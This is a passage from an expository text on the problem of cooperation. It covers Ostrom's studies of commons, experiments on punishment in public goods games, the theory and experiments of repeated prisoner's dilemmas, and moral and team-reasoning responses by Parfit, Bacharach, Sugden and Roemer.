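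The players also need a reason to think the guard will do the job. According to theories of the state, a ruler who keeps the surplus from an orderly society loses money when people break the rules, and so has an interest in punishing them. But such a ruler may be expensive for everyone else. Each of the four players gains 12 tokens from full cooperation, so a ruler could charge each of them almost 12 and still leave them slightly better off than with no ruler, and a ruler with an army can take more.

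Ostrom's own model lets the herders control what they pay for enforcement. They negotiate a contract, hire someone to enforce it and split the cost, and each can veto any proposal. Neither will accept an unequal split, and they will sign as long as each pays less than the 10 they stand to gain. She compares this to businesses that take their disputes to private arbitrators and to sports leagues that hire their own monitors. The model still assumes an enforcer who never fails, so it bears more on who writes the rules than on Elster's question.

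### The meadows of Törbel

To learn how people deal with Elster's problem in practice, Ostrom studied groups that had governed a shared resource for a very long time. One was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, which she describes using the anthropologist Robert Netting's work. The villagers grow grain, vegetables and hay on private plots, and own the high summer pastures, forests, irrigation system and paths in common.

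Written records of land rights in Törbel go back to 1224. In 1483 the residents formed an association to better regulate the pastures, forests and waste land. Buying land in the village did not give an outsider any right to the common land, and the existing members decided whom to admit.

A rule of 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes mostly from private meadows, so a family needs more hay of its own before it can expand its share of the common grass. Herdsmen look after all the cows together and make cheese from the milk, and each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent. Somebody therefore has to count the cows as soon as they go up, and the count also shows who has broken the rule. A local official fines offenders and keeps half of each fine.

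That last provision is one reply to Elster. An official who catches a rule-breaker gets paid for it, and the offender provides the money.

The villagers vote on the statutes. All the local cattle owners belong to an association that meets every year, elects officials and organises repairs to roads, huts and corrals. Each owner contributes labour or money roughly in proportion to their number of cows. For timber, a forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. The households entitled to wood cut them together, stack the logs in roughly equal piles and draw lots for the piles. Nobody may cut trees at any other time, so anyone who does is easy to spot.

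The pasture has remained productive for centuries. The same families have owned private fields alongside the common land for at least five hundred years, so Ostrom rejects the idea that common ownership survived there because nobody thought of an alternative. Netting thought common ownership suited land that has low, unreliable yields per hectare, is hard to improve, and has to be used in large stretches by large groups. Late marriage, emigration, and long gaps between births also kept the village's population small for much of its history, which must have made restraint easier.

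### What lasting arrangements have in common

Ostrom compared Törbel with mountain villages in Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their particular rules differed a great deal, but she found eight features they shared, though the eighth applies only to the larger systems.

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and the amount people may take matches what they have to contribute.
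3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Larger systems organise these tasks in layers, from the single canal up to the whole river.

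She called this list speculative and did not claim that every feature was necessary. She also chose these cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government is possible but not how often it succeeds.

The fourth and fifth features bear most directly on the regress. Elster assumed that watching others is burdensome and that the watcher gains nothing from it. Ostrom found that both assumptions could be wrong. When irrigators take turns at a canal, the next farmer in line is waiting at the gate and will notice if the current one runs over. In Alanya, a fishing town in Turkey, about a hundred fishers draw lots every September for a list of named fishing spots, and each moves to the next spot every day. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early, so anyone who tries to take it will meet the person with the most reason to object. The fishers have settled the few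 violations at the local coffeehouse.

Watching can also show villagers whether others are following the rules. Most are willing to comply provided that most others do, so a villager who checks and finds no cheating learns that it's safe to go on complying. When a neighbour breaks a rule in a bad year, a small fine reminds them of it without causing resentment. Ostrom thinks this is why first penalties are often surprisingly low. In one Japanese village in the 1930s, nearly everyone took more wood than the rules allowed and knew that their neighbours were doing the same. The inspectors kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary, and the commons survived. In another village, during a severe drought, the temptation to break the dikes was so great that all the adult men patrolled them together every night.

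These explanations mostly assume that people expect to live beside each other for life. A villager who would never see the others again would gain nothing from knowing whether they keep the rules.

### Do self-made rules refute the argument?

Ostrom gives several counterexamples, including Törbel and Alanya, to the claim that only central government or private ownership can save a shared resource. Any one of them is enough to refute it.

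The villagers have a coordination mechanism, so Ostrom's cases don't refute the claim that people need one. A fine for an extra cow changes the payoffs, so it is a binding device in the same sense as a fine imposed by a king. The villagers show that the players themselves can write the contract and appoint someone to collect the fine. The cases also don't show that rational players can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with no enforcement. Ostrom argues that reputation and shared norms weren't enough to keep people cooperating even in these close communities, or the villagers wouldn't have spent time and money on guards.

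It is also doubtful whether these villagers were ever in a prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom thinks an open pasture is often one, since no herder has a reason to leave grass for strangers. But she says that once a fixed group controls access, the game no longer has a dominant strategy and may look more like chicken or an assurance game. Treating the villagers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma is the careless use of the model that Amadae complains about.

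The state also played some part in these cases. The fishers of Alanya deposit their signed list with the mayor and the local police each year, and national law gives their cooperative some authority over local arrangements. Törbel lies within a canton and a federation that recognise its rules. The cases are good evidence that a state need not enforce such rules day to day, but weaker evidence about how the rules would fare with no state at all, which was Hobbes's question.

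### Will people pay to punish?

Laboratory experiments can isolate the choice of whether to punish from the influence of police, neighbours and long-standing custom. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) reports the numerical results.

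Eight people played 20 to 30 rounds. In each round they divided 10 or 25 tokens each between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared pool, which paid well at first but less per token as the group put more in. The group earned the most when it put a total of 36 tokens in the pool, but self-interested players would be expected to put in 64. With 10 tokens each, they would then earn 66 cents per person each round instead of 91. This isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma, since each player's best choice depends on how much the others invest, but here too, players acting in their own interest leave the group worse off.

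In some sessions the players met to talk before each round. In others they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a larger fine on another player. Finally, groups that had played the game before could decide for themselves whether to have fines and how large to make them.

| Tokens each | Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No talk, no fines | 37% |
| 10 | Talk before every round | close to 100% |
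| 25 | No talk, no fines | −3% |
| 25 | Talk before every round | 62% |
| 25 | Fines only | 39%, but the cost of fees and fines wiped out the improvement |
| 25 | One discussion, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| 25 | Group adopted its own system of fines | 93% |
| 25 | Group declined to adopt one | 56% |

A selfish player has no reason to pay to fine someone in the last round and, reasoning backwards, no reason to do so in any earlier round. Yet the players fined each other often, and more often when fining cost less. Fines alone did little good, but players who had first agreed on what to do used them much more profitably. Groups that chose to adopt their own system of fines broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time, against 42 per cent in groups that chose not to. Only six groups had this choice, and the four that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to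 begin with.

Since the same eight people played together throughout and didn't know exactly when the game would end, a player might have punished others to benefit in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, designed an experiment to remove this motive. In Zurich, 112 students played the public goods game described above, and all of them knew it would last ten rounds. Some stayed in the same group ("partners"), and others joined a new group at random every round ("strangers"). Each student played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions.

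When punishment was available, players saw what each member of the group had given and could then assign penalty points. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, further points cost more, and each point took away 10 per cent of the offender's earnings for that round. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24. If each of the three then assigns one point, the free rider is left with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 each player gets when all four give everything. Three people can therefore make free riding unprofitable for one token each. But they assign the points after the tokens are in the pot, when a selfish player would rather keep 24 tokens than spend one on punishment. If all the players are selfish and know this about each other, nobody will punish, so nobody will give.

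The students behaved very differently.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Players mostly punished those who gave less than the group's average, and punished them more the further they fell short. Partners who were punished for giving less than everything raised their contribution in the next round 89 per cent of the time. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two players met more than once, and found no significant difference from the strangers' results.

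The experiment weakens the regress objection for groups of real people. Elster asked what a selfish person would gain by punishing others. Among strangers, such a person gains nothing, but enough people punish anyway to make selfish people contribute more. Students who gave nothing in most rounds without punishment gave 10 to 12 tokens more when others could punish them. As with promises, the reason seems to be that many people care about more than money, and dislike, for example, giving while others take. The logic of the objection still holds for players who care only about their own tokens and know that everyone else does too.

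Punishment is also wasteful, since both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. In the early rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 per cent more by the last. Strangers earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

Fehr and Gächter decided for their players whether punishment was available. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose it. At the start of each of 30 rounds, players joined either a group whose members could reward or punish each other or a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. Free riders in the other group did well for a while, but contributions there collapsed, and by the end nearly everyone had moved to the group with sanctions and was contributing almost everything.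 The experimenters set up both groups, though, so the experiment did not address Bates's question of how people create new rules.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found a more serious limit in 2008, when they ran a similar public goods game with students in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished almost only those who gave too little. In others, they punished generous players about as heavily as stingy ones, and in several of these, allowing punishment did not raise contributions. Fehr and Gächter had seen a little of this in Zurich, and suspected that some free riders were taking revenge on the people they thought had punished them. In the 16-city study, punishment of generous players was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar cheating. The comparison can't establish whether good government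 leads people to punish well or the other way round. But where players don't agree on what deserves punishment, letting everyone punish leaves them closer to the conflict Hobbes wanted to escape.

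## Playing the same partner again

The villagers of Törbel expected to live beside each other for life. People who will meet again can reward or punish each other by how they behave next time, without an official to collect fines. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play round after round and each can see what the other did in every earlier round.

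Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ (delta) that another follows. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is four if δ is 3/4, but the players never know during a round whether it is the last. We can also include impatience in δ. A player who thinks another round is 80 per cent likely, and who values a point in the next round at 90 per cent of a point now, has a δ of 0.72.

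### A threat that costs nothing to carry out

Suppose Column cooperates until Row defects, and from then on defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, or grim. Row can respond in two ways:

1. If Row always cooperates, Row gets 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ) on average.
2. If Row defects, Row gets 5 in that round. Column then defects for ever, so Row does best to keep defecting and gets 1 in each later round. The total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ) on average.

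Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4δ for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2. When δ is exactly 1/2, the players expect two rounds, and Row expects 3 + 3 = 6 from cooperating and 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting.

For any payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). T − R is what a defector gains at once, and T − P is how far the defector's payoff falls afterwards. S doesn't appear, because Row is certain that Column will start by cooperating.

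Column also has good reason to carry out the threat. Once Row has defected, both players expect defection forever, and defecting is the best reply to that. Column gives up nothing by punishing Row, whereas Fehr and Gächter's students had to give up tokens to punish a free rider. Two players who both use grim are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the other from any point in the game, including ones the players don't expect to reach.

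### Tit for tat

Under the grim strategy, a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat is more forgiving. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

With the standard payoffs, tit for tat can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 2/3. Row can defect once, cooperate in the next round while Column retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Row gains 2 in the first of these rounds, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 in the second, by getting 0 instead of 3. The second round happens only with probability δ, so Row doesn't gain on average if 3δ is at least 2. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S). Row could also defect for ever, which gives the same result as against grim, so the earlier condition must also hold.

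Retaliating is not always in Column's interest. Suppose both players use tit for tat and Row defects by accident. Column defects in the next round while Row cooperates, and they keep taking turns to exploit each other. From that round on, Column's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If Column ignored the accident, both would cooperate again and Column would get 3 in every round, which is better if δ is above 2/3. So when the future matters enough for tit for tat to deter Row from defecting, Column would usually do better not to retaliate.

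### Many equilibria

Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, no matter how likely another round is. If Column will defect whatever Row does, Row loses a point each time Row cooperates and gains nothing later.

There are many other equilibria between permanent defection and full cooperation. By the folk theorem, if the players care enough about the future, any average payoffs they could reach by some pattern of play can arise in an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than they could guarantee alone, which is 1 point a round in the standard game. For example, both players could cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row defects and Column cooperates. If either departs from this, both defect for ever. Row then averages about 4 points a round and Column about 1.5 if they keep to the pattern. Column will accept this if δ is at least about 0.85, because departing from it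 would mean getting only 1 point in every later round. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

Players therefore have to settle on the same equilibrium. We can see the difficulty by supposing that each player chooses between grim and always defecting. If δ is 3/4, these are the average totals:

| | Column uses grim | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
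| **Row uses grim** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Row always defects** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. Row no longer gains by defecting against a partner who would cooperate, but still loses a point by trusting a partner who always defects. Grim is better than always defecting if Row thinks there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that Column uses it too. When δ is 0.6, the chance has to be more than 1 in 2. When δ is 0.5, grim is only as good as always defecting, even if Row is certain that Column uses grim. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) describes repeated games as, in a way, coordination games once δ is high enough.

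### Is repetition a coordination mechanism?

Neighbours usually meet again because they live near each other, so nobody added their repeated dealings to the game as a mechanism. But people can also arrange repetition on purpose. A shop may prefer a standing order to a single purchase because a supplier who cheats would then lose future sales.

In repeated play, the players themselves can penalize a defection through their later moves. Repetition isn't a binding device, because each round has the same two moves and a lone defector still gets 5. It isn't a signal either, since it gives the players no recommendation. Repeated play is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rational players can reach joint cooperation only with a binding device. It doesn't refute the looser claim that the game must change in some way.

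Signals also become useful when the players meet repeatedly. In a one-shot game, Row gains by ignoring a mediator who tells both players to cooperate. In the repeated game, if δ is above 1/2 and the mediator tells both players to use grim, each does best to obey if they expect the other to obey. So the players may still need help, but advice or a conversation could be enough.

### A known last round

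These results depend on the players not knowing which round will be the last. Suppose both know they will play exactly 100 rounds. No one can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, defecting in round 99 cannot make round 100 any worse for them, so they defect then too. The same goes for round 98, and so on back to the first. This is backward induction, the same reasoning that kept Hume's first farmer from helping. Always defecting is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and each player gets 100 points instead of the 300 they would get by always cooperating.

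Players can cooperate throughout a game with a δ of 0.99, which also lasts 100 rounds on average, so the length of the game does not cause the trouble.

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain of the other's certainty, and so on. A little doubt can break the argument. Suppose Row and Column will play ten rounds, and Row thinks Column either uses grim or always defects. Against grim, Row gets 30 by using grim and 14 by always defecting. Against a player who always defects, Row gets 9 by using grim and 10 by always defecting. Row should prefer grim if there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that Column uses it. With 100 rounds, a chance of 1 in 197 is enough. Row would do even better by using grim until the last round and then defecting. In 1982, David Kreps and three other economists showed that doubts of this kind can lead rational players to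 cooperate for much of a game of fixed length.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Row may have reason to cooperate even when certain that Column is rational, if Row thinks Column might believe that Row doubts this. The backward induction argument also requires players to ignore evidence from earlier rounds. Even if Column has cooperated for fifty rounds, which no one following backward induction would do, Row must still expect Column to defect in the next. Some philosophers conclude that the usual assumptions about rationality are self-defeating here. A player might do better by acting irrationally from the start, because the other player would then have reason to doubt the first player's rationality.

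Other explanations suppose that players have limits. The economist Roy Radner considered players who are content to get close to the highest payoff available. If Column uses grim for 100 rounds, Row gets 300 points by cooperating throughout and at most 302, by defecting only in the last round. A player who doesn't care about a difference of less than 1 per cent has no reason to defect. Another approach models players as machines with few internal states. A machine with too few states can't count to 100, so it can't wait until the last round to defect.

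### The hundred rounds of 1950

Flood and Dresher's experiment had a known last round. Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners' Dilemma* identifies the players as the economist Armen Alchian and his RAND colleague John Williams. The payoffs were in pennies and favoured one player, here called Column, over the other, Row. Row cooperated 68 times and Column 78 times, according to Stanford University, and Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives their earnings. Together, these figures determine how often each pair of moves occurred.

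| | Rounds | Row's payoff each time | Column's payoff each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | ½ | 1 |
| Only Row cooperated | 8 | −1 | 2 |
| Only Column cooperated | 18 | 1 | −1 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | ½ |
| **Total earned** | 100 | 40 cents | 65 cents |

If both had always defected, Row would have earned nothing and Column 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, Row would have earned 50 cents and Column a dollar.

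The two began cooperating after about ten rounds. Row resented Column's larger payoff and defected from time to time, and Column usually retaliated in the next round. In a log of the game, Column called Row "the stinker" and complained that "he can't stand success". Both players worried in their notes about the last few rounds. They cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Row defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

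Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people tend to split the difference rather than play Nash equilibria. Nash replied that the players had really played one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player does. He agreed that always defecting was the only exact equilibrium, but pointed out that cooperating until the other player defects, and then defecting forever, was "very nearly" an equilibrium and would be a true one if the game had no fixed end. He thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason all the way back from the last one, so he expected the players to cooperate, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

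The last 18 rounds fit this description well. Nash was surprised at how much money the two had lost by defecting earlier, and commented, "One would have thought them more rational." He also suggested a better test, in which players would keep changing partners and learn nothing about others' choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation. One experiment with a single pair of colleagues could not settle the matter, but Nash had described grim trigger, games without a fixed end, and near-equilibrium in a few sentences, decades before most of the theory was written.

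### Players with experience

To make the ending uncertain, modern experimenters have a computer decide after each round whether the game continues, with a probability δ that the players know. When the game ends, each player starts a new one with someone else. The first such experiments, in the 1970s and 1980s, gave people only one game each and found that a higher δ made little difference to cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants, in which people played many games. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the payoffs Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used in 1978.

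| Chance of another round | 10.5% | 50% | 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's own result, one game | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for a seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for a fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People learn to respond to the chance of another round, and its effect grows from 13 points in the first game to 61 in the fifteenth. Overall cooperation may have been lower in 1978 because participants played against a programmed opponent and only the best player won a prize.

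The theory predicts fairly well where cooperation will fail. In the pooled data, 14 per cent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent did when it was high enough. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette had also found that cooperation declined when δ was too low. The theory allows for limited cooperation even when δ is high enough, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium, but many people missed an outcome that would have been better for both players.

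How risky it is to trust the other player explains much of the difference. In two experiments δ was 0.875 and grim was the better choice for anyone who thought the other player equally likely to use grim or always defect. In one, 86 per cent cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In the other, where players lost far more if they were exploited, only about a third did. That loss evidently affects people's choices, although it doesn't affect the threshold for grim. People also learn from each other, and those whose last partner had started by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one, who was usually a different person.

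Dal Bó and Fréchette also report that in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, most people's choices matched always defecting, grim or tit for tat. Hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. This suggests that people cooperated in these games mainly because their partner could retaliate, which is what the theory requires.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined games with a known last round. Students in New York played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Joint cooperation always gave each player a payoff of 51, and joint defection gave each 39. When the temptation to defect was strong, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5. When it was weak, they got 63 and 22. The second column below shows how sure a player must be that the other will play grim for grim to be better than always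 defecting. The last two columns cover games from the sixteenth on.

| Game | Certainty needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Strong temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Weak temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Weak temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

By backward induction, everyone should defect from the first round in all four games. People seem to cooperate more in longer games because they have more to gain by it, while a player who cooperates with a defector still loses only one round. Many researchers thought the reason was that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs in the two middle games so that players had to be equally sure of their partner's cooperation for it to be worth cooperating themselves, although one game was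 twice as long. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two.

With practice, most students came to cooperate until a round of their own choosing and then defect. Someone who expects a partner to start defecting in round five does best to start in round four, so the first defection gradually moved earlier. In the longer game with the weaker temptation, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier every ten games. The students were learning backward induction from experience, but very slowly. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned and used the estimates to simulate further play. After 1,000 repetitions of the longer game with the weaker temptation, the simulated students were still cooperating in the early rounds, although less and less. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent.

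In *Facing the Grim Truth*, a more recent study, people played repeated dilemmas against robots. Cognitive ability predicted how often they made errors, while other personal traits predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation. So some people seem to cooperate for reasons other than the threat of retaliation.

### Repeated play and the case for the state

The political theorist Michael Taylor used repeated games to criticise Hobbes's argument. In *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor, 1987), a revision of a 1976 book, he says the most persuasive case for the state is that without one, people would not provide themselves with public goods such as social order and defence. He objects that people face most problems of this kind repeatedly, so the one-shot game is the wrong model. He prefers a game that people repeat indefinitely while valuing the future less than the present. In that game,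 they can cooperate on condition that others do, without a government to make them. He also argues that many public goods problems are games of chicken or assurance, where some cooperation is likely even in a single round.

Taylor's argument shows that cooperation without a state is possible, but the folk theorem leaves it uncertain whether people would achieve it, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Hobbes could also reply that people without a government have a low δ. He thought life without one was so insecure that nobody would work for a later benefit. People who may not survive the year have little to lose from a neighbour's future hostility, and with the standard payoffs grim cannot sustain cooperation when δ is below 1/2. If Hobbes is right, a government that only kept people alive would make them more willing to cooperate in all their other dealings.

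Taylor distrusts laboratory evidence on these questions. He thinks experiments are too short for people to weigh the present against a distant future, and that the payments are too small to bring out rational behaviour, so he prefers historical studies. Ending games at random partly addresses the first complaint, because a chance that the game will stop affects players' incentives in the same way as impatience does. The second is still partly valid, since the students in Embrey and colleagues' study earned between $12 and $35.

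Taylor also thinks that conditional cooperation becomes harder as groups grow. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each in the public goods game, and everyone gives everything until somebody holds back, after which nobody gives again. A player who holds back gets 44 tokens in that round instead of 32, then 20 in each later round, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 12/24, or 1/2. With 100 players and the same multiplier, it requires at least 0.62, which is not much higher. The greater difficulty is that everybody has to take part. If each player is 95 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all the others will is 86 per cent in a group of four and less than 1 per cent in a group of 100.

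A group can tolerate a few free riders, but Taylor shows that a repeated dilemma with many players can then become a game of chicken. Three of the four players can keep each other giving everything if δ is at least 3/4, but each would rather be the fourth, who free rides in every round.

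## Players who want or reason differently

Players who want something other than their own gain, or who reason differently, may cooperate without the fine, delegate or future round that a selfish player needs to make cooperating worthwhile. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the moral philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people already solve many prisoner's dilemmas this way and often have no other way to solve them.

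### Political and moral solutions

Parfit calls a solution political if it changes people's situation. A government can make defecting impossible, for example with a tax that nobody can escape, or it can make defecting worse than cooperating, as when an army shoots deserters. A solution is psychological if it changes the people themselves. Some psychological changes solve only one problem, as when soldiers come to prefer death to dishonour. Parfit was more interested in four changes that might solve any prisoner's dilemma, which he calls moral solutions:

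- People become trustworthy. Each promises to cooperate provided that the others promise too, and then keeps the promise.
- People become reluctant to free ride. Each prefers to cooperate if many others will.
- People become Kantians, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Each does only what they could rationally want everyone to do.
- People become more altruistic, and cooperate because it helps the others.

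Trustworthy people still have to talk to each other, and people who merely dislike free riding need assurance that others will cooperate, so both may need a signal. Kantians and altruists don't need one, so if enough of them exist, players can reach joint cooperation without a coordination mechanism.

Moral solutions also work where nobody can enforce cooperation. Parfit's example is a large community in which each person could sometimes help a stranger at a small cost. The stranger is unlikely ever to return the favour, and no police force could catch everyone who walks past. Like Bates and Elster, Parfit saw that setting up a political solution is itself a public good. He concluded that a group may never get one unless some members are willing to do their share without a reward. This reverses the usual argument, because the institution then depends on the motives it was supposed to replace.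 He admitted, though, that situations are often easier to change than people.

If a person becomes more altruistic, cooperating may no longer be worse for him, and Parfit says that the dilemma then disappears. Someone else may cooperate while admitting that it is still worse for him. If everyone does this, they all get the better result, but by Parfit's definition they are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

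### Caring about the other player

Suppose each player values a point for the other player α (alpha) times as much as a point for themselves, where α is 0 for a selfish player and 1 for an impartial one. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α to a player if the other cooperates and 5α if the other defects. Defecting is worth 5 if the other cooperates and 1 + α if the other defects.

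1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3α is greater than 5, so α has to be above 2/3.
2. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 5α is greater than 1 + α, so α has to be above 1/4.

| α | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Chicken |
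| 0.8 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 4 | Cooperation dominates |

A little goodwill therefore doesn't change the outcome. Two players who each value the other's points a fifth as much as their own still both defect.

When α is between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is chicken, so a player should cooperate only with a defector. This is because cooperating with a defector loses the player 1 point and gives the other 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses the player 2 and gives the other 3. When α is 0.5 and both players randomise, each cooperates two times in three and they average about 2.6 points each, which is much better than joint defection but worse than joint cooperation.

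Above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, so the altruist needs neither information about the other player nor trust in them. The altruist cooperates even with a selfish partner, who takes 5 points and leaves the altruist with none.

The two thresholds, (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P), depend on the payoffs. In Bill and Rose's swap both are 1/3, because a cap is always worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person. In Narahari's game, where T is 6 and R is 2, a player would have to value the other's points twice as much as their own before cooperating became dominant. Even two impartial players would be playing chicken in that game.

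Caring only about the other player can also leave both players worse off. Suppose each of two people can give the other 1 point by giving up 3 of their own. If both care only about the other, both will give, and each will lose 2 points overall. Parfit mentions that pure altruists can face this kind of problem, so the altruism he recommends includes concern for oneself.

### Asking what "we" should do

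Altruists, like selfish players, consider each move the other player might make and pick their own best reply, but they value the outcomes differently. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a theory of team reasoners, who instead ask "What should we do?", find the pair of moves that is best for the group, and do their own part in it. In the standard game, joint cooperation gives the group 6 points and every other outcome gives it less, so a team reasoner who wants the largest total cooperates.

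Much of the case for this theory comes from a game with no conflict. Two players each choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, each gets 2, and if both choose low, each gets 1. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Almost anyone would choose high, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual assumptions. High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position. Both choosing low is also an equilibrium.

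Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, counts this among the cases where the standard theory of rational choice breaks down. The principle that players will settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone is appealing, he writes, but "lacks rational justification". Altruism doesn't help, because adding a fraction α of the other player's payoff to one's own only multiplies every payoff in this game by 1 + α. A team reasoner chooses high, because the group does best when both players do.

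Parfit found the same gap in moral theory. Two people who each do whatever has the best consequences, given what the other does, can be stuck with the second-best outcome. His remedy, which is close to team reasoning, is that each person should also ask whether they belong to a group that could have acted in a better way, and whether they could have persuaded the group to do so.

The high and low game doesn't settle whether players reason as a group, because a simpler explanation also works. A player who thinks the other is choosing at random expects 1 point from high and half a point from low, and so chooses high without thinking about the group.

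Team reasoners also have to consider whether the other player reasons the same way. Bacharach thought that people slip into thinking as "we" because of how they see their situation, and he allowed that some members of the group might never do so. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability ω and otherwise defects. The players' expected total is 2 + 6ω − 2ω² if team reasoners cooperate and 2 if they defect. A group that wants the largest total should therefore have its team reasoners cooperate however rare they are, since even a lone cooperator raises the total from 2 to 5.

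The answer changes if the group cares about its worse-off member, who gets 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and 1 if neither does. Cooperating then gives an expected score of 3ω² + (1 − ω)², which is greater than the 1 from mutual defection only if ω is above 1/2. So what a team reasoner should do depends on the group's goal, which the theory doesn't specify.

In Sugden's more conditional version of the theory, people have reason to do their part only if they have some assurance that the others are team reasoners too. They might still need a conversation or a public announcement to get that assurance, but they would not need anyone to enforce cooperation.

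### Asking what everyone should do

The economist John Roemer proposed a different rule, Kantian optimization, which he sets out in *How We Cooperate* (2019). Each player asks which move they would most like everyone to make. In the standard game, Row gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so Row cooperates. Row ignores the outcomes where only one player cooperates, because the rule compares cases where everyone makes the same move. The 3 and the 1 are both Row's own points, so Row isn't acting out of altruism.

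Roemer extends the rule to people who have different amounts to contribute. Suppose fishers who share a lake each choose how many hours to fish. They are in what Roemer calls a Kantian equilibrium when none of them would like everybody's hours to rise or fall by the same percentage. Because each fisher imagines everyone fishing longer, they take into account the fish that extra hours take from the others, which a selfish fisher would ignore. Roemer proves that if each fisher's catch is proportional to the hours they put in, this equilibrium is Pareto optimal.

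The table shows what each kind of player does in three games. The team reasoner here wants the largest total, and the players have no coin that both can see.

| | Selfish | Impartial (α = 1) | Team reasoner | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard prisoner's dilemma** | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Narahari's game** | Defects | Does the opposite of what they expect the other to do | Cooperates with probability 2/3 | Cooperates with probability 2/3 |
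| **High and low** | Matches what they expect the other to do | Matches what they expect the other to do | Chooses high | Chooses high |

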